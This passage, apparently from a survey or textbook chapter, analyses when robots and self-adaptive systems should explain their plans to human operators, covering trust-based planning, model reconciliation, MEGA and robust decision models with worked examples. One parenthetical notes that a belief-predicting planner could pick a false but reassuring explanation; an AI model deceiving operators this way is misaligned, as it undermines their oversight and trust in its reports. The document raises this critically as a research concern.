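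In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) estimated the probabilities from human behaviour and then tested the resulting planner. Participants played missions in which they searched 15 buildings for gunmen. A robot inspected each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and its recommendations were right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but a player in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds.

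The planner chose how much information the robot gave with its recommendation. At low transparency, the robot reported only whether it had detected gunmen. Medium transparency added a bar showing the sensor's reading, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building.

When the robot recommends light armour, following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, whereas heavy armour always takes 7. A player who has only the recommendation should therefore ignore it and wear heavy armour. The images could help by letting players judge for themselves when light armour is safe, but examining them takes time.

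The model has two hidden variables, trust and workload, and each is either low or high. Akash and colleagues assume that trust affects only whether people accept a recommendation and that workload affects only how long they take to respond. They fitted the model to data from 196 people who had played at fixed levels of transparency.

The fitted probabilities show how much one decision changes the planner's estimate of trust. Players began with high trust with probability 0.87. They accepted a recommendation with probability 0.979 if their trust was high and rejected it with probability 0.997 if it was low. If the planner's estimated probability of high trust is 0.87 before a decision, a single rejection lowers it to 0.13 and a single acceptance raises it to more than 0.999. In this model, high trust is therefore almost equivalent to having accepted the latest recommendation, so a player who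 rejects bad advice after studying the images counts as distrustful.

Response times are less conclusive. The initial probability of high workload was 0.69. According to the fitted curves, an answer after 3 seconds raises it to almost 0.99, while an answer after 1 second lowers it only to about 0.58. The planner also can't tell whether a slow player is overloaded, thinking carefully, or looking away from the screen.

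The best policy depended on how Akash and colleagues weighted good decisions against fast ones. With equal weights, the robot never showed the images. When good decisions counted for much more, it showed them if the player's trust was very likely to be high, so that the player wouldn't follow a faulty recommendation without thinking. This is almost the opposite of a surprise trigger, which prompts an explanation when people seem likely to disagree.

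### What else the planner can hide and ask

Akash and colleagues simplified the planning by assuming that the hidden state becomes visible after the next action. This makes the calculation much faster, but it also leaves the planner no reason to ask the operator a question, because any action is assumed to reveal the operator's state, so in the web shop example the planner would never ask.

In *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020) let a robot ask questions. In their kitchen, a person makes sandwiches while the robot pours juice, and the two can't work at the same spot at the same time. The hidden state is the person's intention, such as where they will go next. The robot can announce its own next step, ask where the person is going, or tell them where to make the next sandwich. It also plans its movements,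 so it can wait or work elsewhere if that is better than talking.

CommPlan uses a communication cost that the developers set by hand. In the kitchen, a message costs 1 point if at least three seconds have passed since the last one and up to 15 points if it follows immediately. Unhelkar and colleagues also keep one simple rule in the planner, assuming that the robot should always answer the person's questions. Data on how people respond to messages is difficult to collect, so developers can learn part of the model from observed behaviour and specify the rest themselves. They may therefore be making an educated guess about how a message changes behaviour, which is the part of the model that matters most for explanations.

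*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) builds on earlier work that treats the hidden variable as a lasting trait. It describes a robot that estimates how willing its partner is to adapt to the robot's way of doing a task, and combines speech with physical action to guide the partner towards a better way. A trait is easier to track than a passing state because old observations remain relevant. The web shop could estimate over several weeks how readily an operator accepts unfamiliar requests, but that estimate wouldn't show whether the operator has read tonight's quota warning.

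### Does the planner beat a simple rule?

Luebbers and colleagues compared their value-based trigger with two simple rules. Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched three recorded games of 21 turns each and rated the usefulness of each justification from 1 to 5.

| When the system justified its advice | Justifications | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
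| Every fourth turn | 5 | 2.74 |
| When value exceeded cost | 5 | 4.16 |

The last two games contained the same number of justifications, so the difference between 2.74 and 4.16 reflects their timing. The result is encouraging, but it rests on only ten experts watching videos, and a fixed interval is a weak baseline. A rule of justifying every large change of route might have selected nearly the same turns without estimating the player's expectations.

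The averages also don't show whether explaining every turn is worse overall. If a rating of 1 counts as zero benefit and the ratings are added up, the 21 justifications provide 21 × 1.34 = 28.1 points of usefulness and the five well-timed ones provide 5 × 3.16 = 15.8. The well-timed ones are better overall only if each message costs more than about 0.8 points on the same scale. This calculation is crude, especially since the raters may already have taken annoyance into account, but it shows that a high average per message can simply result from sending fewer messages.

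Akash and colleagues tested their planner on 197 new participants. Fixed high transparency led to the best decisions, and fixed low or medium transparency led to the fastest responses. The adaptive policies fell between high and low transparency on both measures, so a designer who cares only about decisions or only about speed would do better with a fixed level. One adaptive policy led to better decisions than fixed medium transparency but slower responses. A robot that chose randomly between low and high transparency would also get intermediate results. To show that tracking trust and workload is worthwhile, an adaptive policy would have to lead to better decisions than random choice at the same speed, but the experiments didn't test random choice.

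Unhelkar and colleagues report that CommPlan improved collaboration in experiments with human participants. According to VentureBeat's *MIT CSAIL's CommPlan AI helps robots efficiently collaborate with humans*, they consider it better than handcrafted rules because it lets robots weigh costs and benefits. An engineer can also weigh costs and benefits when writing a rule, so the planner has an advantage only if it uses information about the operator that the rule leaves out.

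The quota example shows how large that advantage could be. Suppose a veteran and a newcomer take turns on the evening shift. The veteran knows about the quota with probability 0.95 and the newcomer with probability 0.29, so the average is still 0.62. On each of 100 evenings, the shop observes whether the operator overrides its first decision and then chooses whether to explain. For simplicity, assume it can't ask the operator.

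| How the shop decides | Gain over 100 evenings |
|---|---|
| Always explain | −40 |
| Never explain | 0 |
| Explain after an override | 133 |
| Track a separate belief for each operator | 310 |
| Always explain to the newcomer, never to the veteran | 310 |
| Know for certain who needs the explanation | 456 |

A planner that started with the average belief of 0.62 for both operators would explain if there was an override and not otherwise, so it would gain the same 133 points as the rule. With a separate belief for each operator, it gains more than twice as much. But all of the improvement comes from knowing who is on duty, and a rule with one line about the newcomer does just as well.

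Belief tracking becomes more useful when an operator's knowledge changes in a way that the duty roster doesn't show. Suppose the veteran returns from leave and doesn't know that the provider has halved the quota. If the system starts with a belief of 0.95, explaining after one override would still lose the shop about 4.5 points. After a second override, the belief falls to 0.54 and explaining gains about 1 point, but the roster rule wouldn't trigger an explanation all evening. An engineer could add a rule to explain to veterans after two overrides, but would then need another threshold for slow answers, and another for an override followed by a slow answer.

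## When is it better to change the plan than to explain it?

So far, the web shop has either explained an adaptation that would puzzle the operator or stayed silent. It could also choose an adaptation the operator already expects. Subbarao Kambhampati, Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues developed this option at Arizona State University, mostly for robots. They work in automated planning, which computes sequences of actions from a formal description of a task. Their planners weigh the cost of a less efficient plan against the cost of an explanation.

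### An explanation as a set of corrections

The robot plans with a model of its task, which covers the current situation, the goal, and the possible actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The person watching also has a model of the robot's task, which may be out of date. If that model contains a lower-cost plan than the one the robot follows, the robot seems to be making a mistake. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model that make the robot's plan the best one in that model too. The paper calls this process model reconciliation.

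For example, a warehouse robot has to take a spare part to the machine room. The north corridor takes 4 minutes and the south corridor 7. The north corridor reopened this morning after repairs, but the supervisor thinks it is still closed and expects the robot to go south. A single correction, "the north corridor is open", makes the north route the best plan in both the robot's model and the supervisor's.

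In practice, the robot's model and the person's can differ in dozens of ways. The robot doesn't have to correct them all, because most of these differences would have nothing to do with the plan. Correcting only the differences that concern the plan's actions is enough to show that the plan works, but not always that it is the best one. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the person's model.

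A later explanation can invalidate a small one, though. Tomorrow the robot might mention a two-minute goods lift to explain a different trip. The supervisor would then wonder why it didn't use the lift today, not knowing that the lift is too small for the spare part. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define another type, the minimally monotonic explanation, which remains valid whatever the robot explains later. That seems better for an operator who works with the same system for months, but the researchers left it out of their study.

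### How MEGA chooses

The alternative to correcting the person's model is explicable planning, in which the robot follows a plan close to what the person expects, even if it costs more. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combined the two approaches in an algorithm called MEGA. Its inputs are the robot's model, an estimate of the person's model, and a constant, alpha. It returns a plan together with an explanation, which may be empty. The plan must work in the robot's model and be optimal in the person's corrected model. Among the combinations that qualify, MEGA looks for the lowest score:

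```
score  =  number of corrections
          +  alpha × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's own best plan)
```

A low alpha makes detours cheap, so the robot tends to do what the person expects. A high alpha makes it keep to its own best plan and explain more. In the warehouse, the choice changes between 0.2 and 0.5:

| Plan | Corrections | Extra minutes | Score at alpha 0.2 | Score at alpha 0.5 |
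|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go north and explain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go south without explaining | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The robot goes south when alpha is 0.2 and north when alpha is 0.5, with the break-even point at one third. Alpha is easier to set by considering its inverse, the number of minutes the robot will lose to avoid one correction. The robot will lose 5 minutes when alpha is 0.2 and 2 minutes when it is 0.5.

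To find these combinations, MEGA searches through versions of the person's model:

1. It starts with the supervisor's model and no corrections. The best plan there is to go south, with a score of 3 × alpha. That isn't the robot's own best plan, so the search continues.
2. It makes one change that brings the supervisor's model closer to the robot's, here by adding that the north corridor is open. The best plan is now to go north, with a score of 1.
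3. Because going north is also optimal in the robot's model, the search stops, and MEGA returns the combination with the lowest score so far.

The search itself doesn't depend on alpha. A designer who changes alpha only has to compare the stored results again.

In a demonstration, a robot in a collapsed building had to photograph a location while a commander outside followed its progress on an old map. Rubble blocked the route the commander expected. With a low alpha, the robot cleared rubble from another passage and made one correction, telling the commander that the expected route was blocked. With a high alpha, it took a shorter route that the collapse had opened up and had to make three corrections. Even the plan closest to the commander's expectations needed an explanation, which earlier methods for explicable planning couldn't provide.

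The search can take a long time because every version of the person's model is a new planning problem. The number of versions doubles with each difference, from 4 with two differences to 1,024 with ten. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, a later version of the paper, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati used a shortcut that examines only one optimal plan per model and can therefore miss solutions. On six test problems, the search still took between 1 and 45 seconds with two differences, and between 53 seconds and an hour and a half with ten. The researchers point out that users who ask for an explanation get it immediately, because the planner has already computed it. That would help the web shop little during a traffic surge, when customers wait for the plan itself.

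The 2017 score also leaves out the person's effort. Chakraborti and colleagues write that they considered costs only from the robot's point of view, such as limited bandwidth in a collapsed building, and left out how hard an explanation is to interpret and how far the final plan is from the one the person had in mind. The later version also uses the number of corrections as a stand-in for the person's effort. This is convenient, but it assumes that a correction about an open corridor takes as much effort as one about how the robot's brakes work.

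Alpha also applies to a single plan, and a detour does not correct the supervisor's model. At an alpha of 0.2, going south adds 0.6 to the score on every trip, while an explanation adds 1 once. If the robot makes the trip twice and the supervisor remembers the correction, explaining is better because the two detours would add 1.2.

### Explanations as steps in the plan

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, made explanations ordinary actions. The planner no longer searches through versions of the person's model. It keeps two records of each fact, one for the robot's situation and one for what the person believes, and every action can change both. In simplified notation, the warehouse robot would have these actions:

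```
go north              cost 4
                      requires:  the north corridor is open
                      requires:  the supervisor believes it is open

explain the corridor  cost c
                      effect:    the supervisor believes it is open

go south              cost 7
```

The total cost of going north is now 4 + c, so the robot explains if c is below 3 minutes. A cost of c per explanation has the same effect as an alpha of 1/c, but explanations can have different costs, and the planner can choose where in the plan to put each one. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest putting each explanation before the first action it concerns.

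Ordinary actions can inform people too. If the commander thinks a door is locked and watches the robot open it, the robot doesn't need to explain that the door was unlocked. MEGA can't account for this because it can change the person's model only through explicit corrections.

The requirements above ensure that the person thinks the plan will work, but not that they think it is the best one. To ensure both, the planner also has to test whether the finished plan is optimal in the person's updated model. Without this test, finding a valid solution is in the same complexity class as ordinary planning.

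In the paper's main example, a robot has to cross a building that has changed since the commander's map was drawn. The commander wrongly believes one corridor is clear, another is blocked by fire, and a door is locked. A normal move costs 10, going through a door 20, and clearing rubble 50. When an explanation costs 1, the robot takes its own best route and explains the state of both corridors. When an explanation costs 100, the robot goes through the door and explains only that the commander's preferred corridor is blocked.

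| Cost of one explanation | Own best route, two explanations | Route through the door, one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 101 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 280 | 200 |

These totals use the paper's costs and include one move that the printed door route omits. The door route costs 20 more to travel but needs one fewer explanation, so the robot switches to it when an explanation costs more than 20. Sreedharan and colleagues then replaced the requirement that the plan look optimal with a penalty for plans that don't. The robot kept the door route and dropped its last explanation, which left the commander wondering why it had avoided a corridor that looked clear.

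They also compared the method with the faster, approximate version of MEGA on 75 problems from five standard test domains, allowing 30 minutes for each problem. In most domains, they created the second model by making ten random changes.

| Domain | Solved by expectation-aware planning | Solved by approximate MEGA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Elevator | 15 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
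| Gripper | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Satellite | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The new method solved 39 problems, just over half of the total, and the old one solved 22. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the improvement, which was largest in the elevator domain, to the search heuristics that ordinary planners can use. The reported average times are harder to interpret because several exceed the 30-minute limit. The journal article *Planning with mental models* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2024) later brought together MEGA's trade-off and these self-explaining plans.

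### Beliefs about the plan, or chances of acting well

Li, Cámara, Garlan and their co-authors model an explanation as changing the probability that the operator will act well, whereas model reconciliation treats it as changing what the person believes about the plan. In MEGA, the person is an observer who doesn't carry out any part of the plan, so MEGA doesn't need to account for the operator's willingness or capability. It also assumes that the person accepts every correction and then works out the best plan without error.

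The web shop can combine the two approaches by estimating the probability that the operator will accept each adaptation, expected or unexpected. Suppose its best adaptation is worth 100 points but would surprise the operator, so the probability of acceptance is 0.7. Explaining it raises that probability to 0.9 but subtracts 8 points. The shop also has a familiar adaptation worth 90 points, which the operator accepts with probability 0.95. Both adaptations are right, and a rejected one is worth nothing.

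| What the shop does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Proposes the surprising adaptation without explaining | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |
| Explains it first | 0.9 × 100 − 8 = 82 |
| Proposes the familiar adaptation | 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 |

The shop should change its plan, because the familiar adaptation is worth more than the break-even value of about 86 points. If it were worth only 80 points, its expected utility would be 76, and the shop should explain the other adaptation instead.

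If the operator would accept the surprising adaptation with probability 0.95 even without an explanation, the best choice is to propose it silently. That is worth 95 points, more than either alternative could bring. MEGA would never return this solution, because the adaptation isn't optimal in the operator's uncorrected model. The 2019 planner can, but only if it penalizes surprising plans instead of ruling them out. Penalizing them makes more sense for a system that only needs the operator's approval, and the size of the penalty should depend on how often surprised operators reject good adaptations.

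Another difference concerns who is right. In model reconciliation, the robot's model counts as the truth, so any belief that conflicts with it is a misconception. If the supervisor knows that the north corridor will close again at noon and the robot doesn't, the robot may try to correct a true belief. The rule for a supervising operator gave explanations a second use, helping the operator stop wrong adaptations, and that use disappears if the system is right by definition. (A planner that can predict a person's beliefs could also choose a false but reassuring explanation. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, discuss lies of this kind.)

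### Tests with people

Chakraborti and colleagues first tested whether people explain plans by correcting each other's models. Each participant saw a robot's map of a disaster site and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on an imagined teammate's outdated map. Twelve participants had to show that the plans were correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10 had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

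People can produce minimal explanations, but the participants did so mainly when asked to be brief. They were also more convinced that the corrections were necessary than that the corrections were sufficient. Many added notes in their own words, and some compared the plan's cost with that of an alternative. A supervisor may therefore want the kind of contrast Garlan describes as well as the missing facts.

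In a second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation mostly judged the plan correctly, and most of the 27 strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The 2017 and 2019 papers on MEGA appear to report the same 27 people, so their results are not independent confirmation.

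The experiment didn't include a group that judged the same plans with no explanations available. Participants chose when to ask, so those who asked may have differed from those who didn't, or the maps they asked about may have been harder. The results therefore don't provide the change in probability that a self-adaptive planner needs. They do suggest that people can use corrections on a map to judge a route.

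The plans themselves show the trade-off clearly. A balanced plan, in this table, is one between the robot's own best plan and the fully expected one:

| Plan | Average corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Fully expected plan | 0 | 16 |

If these averages described a single task, MEGA would choose the expected plan when alpha is below about 0.13, the balanced plan between 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's own best plan above 0.5.

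But participants asked for explanations about as often with balanced plans as with the robot's best plans, presumably because both looked inefficient on their maps. A balanced plan therefore shortens the explanation but doesn't prevent the interruption. If the interruption itself counts as much as two corrections, the range in which a balanced plan is best shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.5. For an operator who needs a long time to resume work, a fully expected plan or a full explanation would usually be better than a balanced plan.

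Even when the plan was optimal on their own map, participants asked for an explanation almost a third of the time. This figure comes from only 13 responses in the later paper, about four of which were requests. The scoring also encouraged asking. A right answer scored 70 points more than a wrong one, so an explanation was worth losing 5 points for if it raised the chance of a right answer by just over 7 percentage points. Participants had also heard that approving an impossible plan would lose them 400 points, although no plan was impossible.

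Participants also made the opposite mistake: they didn't ask for an explanation in 20 to 25% of the cases in which a plan was suboptimal on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues think this was probably because people can't always work out the best plan, although MEGA assumes they can. Some participants asked nearly every time and others much less often, with few in between. A single alpha for all operators would suit neither group, and Chakraborti and colleagues propose learning it for each person.

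In 2019, Sreedharan and colleagues relied on earlier studies of the components of expectation-aware planning rather than testing the approach itself with people. In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) extended reconciliation to the goals of the system's designer, which may differ from the user's, and evaluated how such explanations affect performance, understanding and trust.

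### When the person's model is uncertain

These planners can compute the right corrections only if they estimate the person's model accurately. A wrong estimate is especially harmful when the robot takes a detour. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that the supervisor already knows the north corridor is open. If she does, an explanation would be redundant, but going south to match what the robot thinks she expects would puzzle her and lose three minutes. Uncertainty about what the operator knows is therefore a reason to prefer explaining, unless the interruption would be very disruptive.

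*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed model of the person with probabilities. An explanation then only has to make a conclusion more probable, not certain, but the person must also find the explanation itself believable. One of the paper's abstract examples fits the web shop. The operator sees a green dashboard and tends to believe that green means the cloud quota isn't exhausted. The shop explains that the quota is exhausted and that an exhausted quota means the reserve machine is needed. If the operator believed this, they would be certain that the machine is needed, but they give the explanation a probability of only about 0.1. If the shop adds that the dashboard is green even though the quota is exhausted, that probability rises to 0.5.

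MEGA would treat the first message as accepted, whereas this method also addresses the belief that kept the operator from accepting it. Vasileiou and colleagues tested it on computational benchmarks, not on people. The system still needs the probabilities in advance and still treats its own model as the truth.

Several recent proposals obtain the person's model through conversation. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to assume a robot assisting people at home or in care already knows the user's model, because users would have to describe everything they believe. It uses a language model to predict where the user's model differs from the robot's. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that both models are incomplete and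 lets either side start a conversation to reconcile them. The supervisor could then tell the robot that the corridor closes at noon. Belle's *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) gives a logical account of such exchanges, in which the user can correct the system's model or suggest actions.

Conversation makes the estimate more realistic but takes more of the operator's time, which should count against explaining. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a procedure for tasks that can't succeed, in which the person proposes a plan, the system identifies the first step that fails, and the person tries again until no plans are left. If the operator has five plausible plans and each exchange takes 20 seconds, the procedure takes 100 seconds of the operator's attention, although a single well-chosen correction might have ruled out all five.

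*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes software for handing a task from one worker to another. The software combines the available reports into an account of the current situation, records each fact's source, and marks where the reports conflict. It does not model the recipient, so at the web shop's shift change it would not need to guess what the incoming operator believes. The operator would probably have to read some things they already know, but they could also see that the dashboard and the provider's records differ on the quota.

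## How far does the decision depend on the assumed operator?

A planner that decides when to explain can be wrong about the operator in several ways, unlike handover software that doesn't model what the incoming operator knows. The web shop's planner may use the right formula with the wrong number, for instance if it assumes an explanation raises acceptance by 12 percentage points when the real increase is 5. The formula may have the wrong shape, such as a straight line when people cope well up to some level of stress and then get much worse. The model may leave out something that matters, such as tiredness at the end of a shift. It may also apply the average of ten operators to each of them.

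The assumed operator model almost certainly contains some error. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a standard Markov decision process requires exact probabilities, which engineers often can't provide, and that estimates from samples contain statistical errors. Cámara and colleagues rely on expert knowledge or field data from similar systems for the delays and effects of tactics, but they had neither for the formulas that turn stress and training into a chance of success.

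### Wrong numbers

In the example of the supervising operator, the explanation was worth 16.8 points before cost. At a cost of 10 points, explaining gains 6.8 points, so the system should explain. If both effects of the explanation shrink by the same proportion, the decision reverses when they fall below about 60% (10 / 16.8) of their assumed size. At that threshold, the explanation would raise the acceptance of right rentals by about 0.07 instead of 0.12, and the rejection of wrong ones by about 0.09 instead of 0.15.

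An error of that size is easy to make. If the shop's engineers observed 50 right rentals with an explanation and 50 without, a measured rise of 0.12 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.13, so they couldn't be confident that the explanation had any effect.

One-way sensitivity analysis changes a single input, keeps the others at their assumed values, and finds the point at which the decision reverses:

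| Input | Assumed value | The system should stay silent if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in acceptance of right rentals | 0.12 | below 0.044 |
| Rise in rejection of wrong rentals | 0.15 | below −0.02 |
| Value of a right rental | 100 | below 37 |
| Damage from a wrong rental | 400 | (never) |
| Share of rentals that are right | 0.9 | (never) |
| Reading time, at half a point a second | 20 seconds | above 33.6 seconds |

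Errors in the inputs can add up, even though each input has a wide margin on its own. If acceptance rises by only 0.06, the gain is still +1.4 points, and if rejection rises by only 0.07, it is +3.6. If both happen, the gain is −1.8. They may well happen together, since an operator who skims the message will benefit less from it whether the rental is right or wrong. Joint sensitivity analysis therefore changes several inputs at once.

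The DCAS study's map of stress and training levels is a joint analysis of this kind, but it varies only the operator's condition. The formulas stay the same, so the map doesn't show how far the border between asking and automating would move if the formulas were wrong. Also varying the uncertain parts of the formulas would quickly become impractical, because each combination of values needs a separate run of the model checker. With 11 values for each input, two inputs take 121 runs and five take 161,051.

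Parametric model checking avoids most of these runs. The engineer leaves the uncertain numbers as symbols, and the tool returns a formula instead of a single result. For the supervisor model, with x for the rise in acceptance of right rentals, y for the rise in rejection of wrong ones, and c for the price of a second, the result would be

```
gain  =  90x + 40y − 20c
```

At half a point a second, the break-even points form the line 90x + 40y = 10. A one-percentage-point change in x affects the result more than twice as much as the same change in y, so the engineers should estimate x more carefully. While the shop is running, the software can insert new estimates into the formula without running the model checker again. However, each policy has its own formula, which can become very long in a model with many steps and several unknowns.

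### The wrong shape

In the 2015 operator model, capability jumps at two levels of training:

| Training | Capability |
|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.81 | 1.00 |

For an operator with no stress, capability equals the chance of success, so adding 0.01 to training at the lower threshold triples that chance. A test of operators probably couldn't measure training that precisely.

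The lower threshold also determines much of the map. The planner never chose an operator with training below 0.4, but that cut-off comes from the assumed formula for capability, not from what the system gains or loses. Choosing the operator broke even at a chance of success between 0.13 and 0.20. If capability equalled training, a calm operator would be worth choosing from a training level in that range, and the planner would choose the operator in roughly 48 to 60% of the map instead of 45%.

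The jumps would affect explanations even more. Suppose an explanation helps as much as an extra 0.05 of training would, but only for the current task. For a calm operator, the chance of success changes as follows:

| Training | With the 2015 formula | If capability equals training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.12 → 0.42 | 0.37 → 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| 0.78 | 0.78 → 1.00 | 0.78 → 0.83 |
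| 0.90 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.95 |

In DCAS, each additional 0.1 of success probability was worth a little over 3 points. If explaining lowered the score by 3 points, a planner with the 2015 formula would explain only to the operators at 0.37 and 0.78. With the straight line, it would explain to none of the operators, so every explanation would result from a jump in the 2015 formula.

Changing the thresholds wouldn't reveal this problem, because moving the lower one from 0.4 to 0.35 would change who receives the explanation but wouldn't remove the jump. A better check is to repeat the analysis with several about equally plausible formulas, such as a straight line, a smooth S-shaped curve and a step. If the decision is the same with all of them, the shape doesn't matter. If it differs, the engineers should test operators at the training levels where the formulas disagree most.

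### Missing causes

A factor missing from the model is harder to notice, because there is no number to vary. Suppose the web shop uses a model in which the operator connects the reserve machine in time with probability 0.7, and the log shows 28 successes in 40 requests. The overall rate matches, even though the model omits a drop during the shift, from 17 successes in 20 requests in the first half to 11 in 20 in the second.

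In the earlier example of an operator who carries out the change, success was worth 80 points more than failure, and an explanation halved the chance of failure at a cost of 10 points. If the difference between early and late is real, the gains from explaining are

| Part of the shift | Chance of success without an explanation | Gain from explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Whole shift, as assumed | 0.70 | +2 |
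| First half | 0.85 | −4 |
| Second half | 0.55 | +8 |

The planner explains every time and gains 2 points per request on average. If it accounted for the time of day, it would explain only in the second half of the shift and gain 4. Changing the single figure of 0.7 could not achieve this, because the planner would still explain either always or never. The engineers have to compare the predictions with what operators did in different circumstances, such as early and late in the shift, as well as with the overall average.

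The decision can also reverse if the operator model leaves out an effect. Suppose the engineers assume that an explanation raises the acceptance of right rentals by 0.12 and doesn't affect wrong ones. The explanation then gains 10.8 points and costs 10, for a net gain of 0.8. If the explanation is simply persuasive, it also raises the acceptance of wrong rentals by 0.12, which loses 4.8 points and turns the net gain into a loss of 4. A sensitivity analysis can't find this error if the model has no parameter for the effect on wrong rentals.

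### One average for different people

Suppose half of the shop's supervisors don't understand its decisions, and an explanation is worth 33.6 points with them. The other half understand the decisions already and gain nothing. The average is still 16.8, so a planner with a single operator model makes the same choice for everybody:

| Cost of explaining | One choice for everybody | Explain only to those who benefit |
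|---|---|---|
| 10 | Explain: +6.8 | +11.8 |
| 20 | Stay silent: 0 | +6.8 |

Separating the two groups gains 5 points per decision at the lower cost and 6.8 at the higher cost, if the system can tell them apart.

Alharbi, Huang and Garlan (2021), in *A Probabilistic Model for Personality Trait Focused Explainability*, propose a framework that treats the operator's personality traits as one of the factors that determine how much the system should explain. They reason that people may benefit from different amounts and frequencies of explanation. They illustrate the framework with Grid, a virtual game that a person and the system play together.

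Alharbi's later dissertation, *A Probabilistic Checking Model for Effective Explainability Based on Personality Traits* (2022), adds the choice of how to present an explanation. It also adds a second example, in which a system and a person collaborate on stock investments. In simulations of both examples, Alharbi reports that performance and utility improve when the system considers personality. These simulations can't show that real people differ this way, because simulated players behave as the model prescribes. If the simulated players' behaviour depends on their traits, an optimal planner that knows the traits can't do worse than one that doesn't, because it could ignore them. A harder test would be to simulate players whose traits don't matter, or matter in the opposite way, and measure how much worse the planner performs.

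There is little direct evidence on whether such traits predict who wants an explanation, and it is mixed. *Working memory and the need for explainable AI* (2025) found no association between working memory capacity and people's need for an AI explanation in any of three scenarios. People who rated themselves higher on intellect had a slightly greater need for one, but only in a scenario about insurance. The paper describes personal investment in the outcome as crucial, which suggests that a planner might learn more from what is at stake for the operator than from a personality test. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, write that people with a low need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking) can make different decisions from people with a high one. That is a reason to measure the trait's effect,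 but a planner can't use it to decide how long an explanation should be.

Even a trait that matters is useful only if it sorts people accurately enough. Suppose the web shop uses a questionnaire to decide which supervisors benefit from explanations, and the questionnaire is right about each group with probability h. At a cost of 10 points, explaining only to the people it selects gains

```
0.5 × h × 23.6  −  0.5 × (1 − h) × 10  =  16.8h − 5
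```

Explaining to everybody without a questionnaire gains 6.8 points, so using the questionnaire is better only if it is right more than about 70% of the time. If it were right 60% of the time, it would gain only about 5.1 points. An engineer can make this comparison before asking anyone to fill in the questionnaire.

### Choosing with ranges instead of exact numbers

Often the engineers know only that a probability lies within some range. A robust MDP accepts such ranges. Suilen and colleagues describe it as a game in which the planner selects actions and an opponent called nature selects the permitted probabilities that are worst for the planner. The planner then looks for the policy with the best worst-case outcome. If each probability has its own range, the model is called an interval MDP. The model checkers PRISM and Storm support methods of this kind, so a planner that already uses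 PRISM doesn't need an entirely new tool.

Suppose the web shop has years of records without explanations but only a few with them. The ranges for silence are therefore narrow and those for explaining wide:

| | Accepts a right rental | Accepts a wrong rental |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| With an explanation | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

The middle of each range is the figure from the earlier example. If the explanation costs 10 points, the expected utilities are

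| | Worst case | Middle of the ranges | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 41 | 44 | 47 |
| Explain | 39.6 | 50.8 | 62 |

A robust planner stays silent because the worst-case score is 41 for silence and 39.6 for explaining, even though explaining is better by 6.8 points in the middle of the ranges. Explaining looks worse mainly because the shop has so little experience with it. If the planner always stays silent, the shop will never gain more experience, so the engineers would have to set aside some rentals to try out explanations.

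The worst case here is also milder than it sounds, because the 39.6 points are an average over right and wrong rentals for the least favourable operator. The method protects the shop against wrong probabilities, but not against bad luck with a particular rental.

A planner can also compare the two options by regret, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best choice for the operator actually on duty. If all four probabilities can vary independently, explaining can fall short of silence by up to 47 − 39.6 = 7.4 points, and silence can fall short of explaining by up to 62 − 41 = 21. A planner that minimizes the largest possible regret should therefore explain, which reverses the earlier decision even though the ranges are the same.

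Independent ranges exaggerate both figures because all four probabilities describe the same operator. An operator who accepts relatively few right rentals without an explanation probably also accepts relatively few with one. Suppose that, for every operator in these ranges, the explanation raises the acceptance of right rentals by 0.06 to 0.18 and lowers the acceptance of wrong ones by 0.08 to 0.22. The gain from explaining then ranges from 5.4 + 3.2 − 10 = −1.4 points to 16.2 + 8.8 − 10 = +15 points. The largest regret falls from 7.4 to 1.4 for explaining and from 21 to 15 for silence. This makes the argument for explaining much stronger, although the worst outcome of each option doesn't change.

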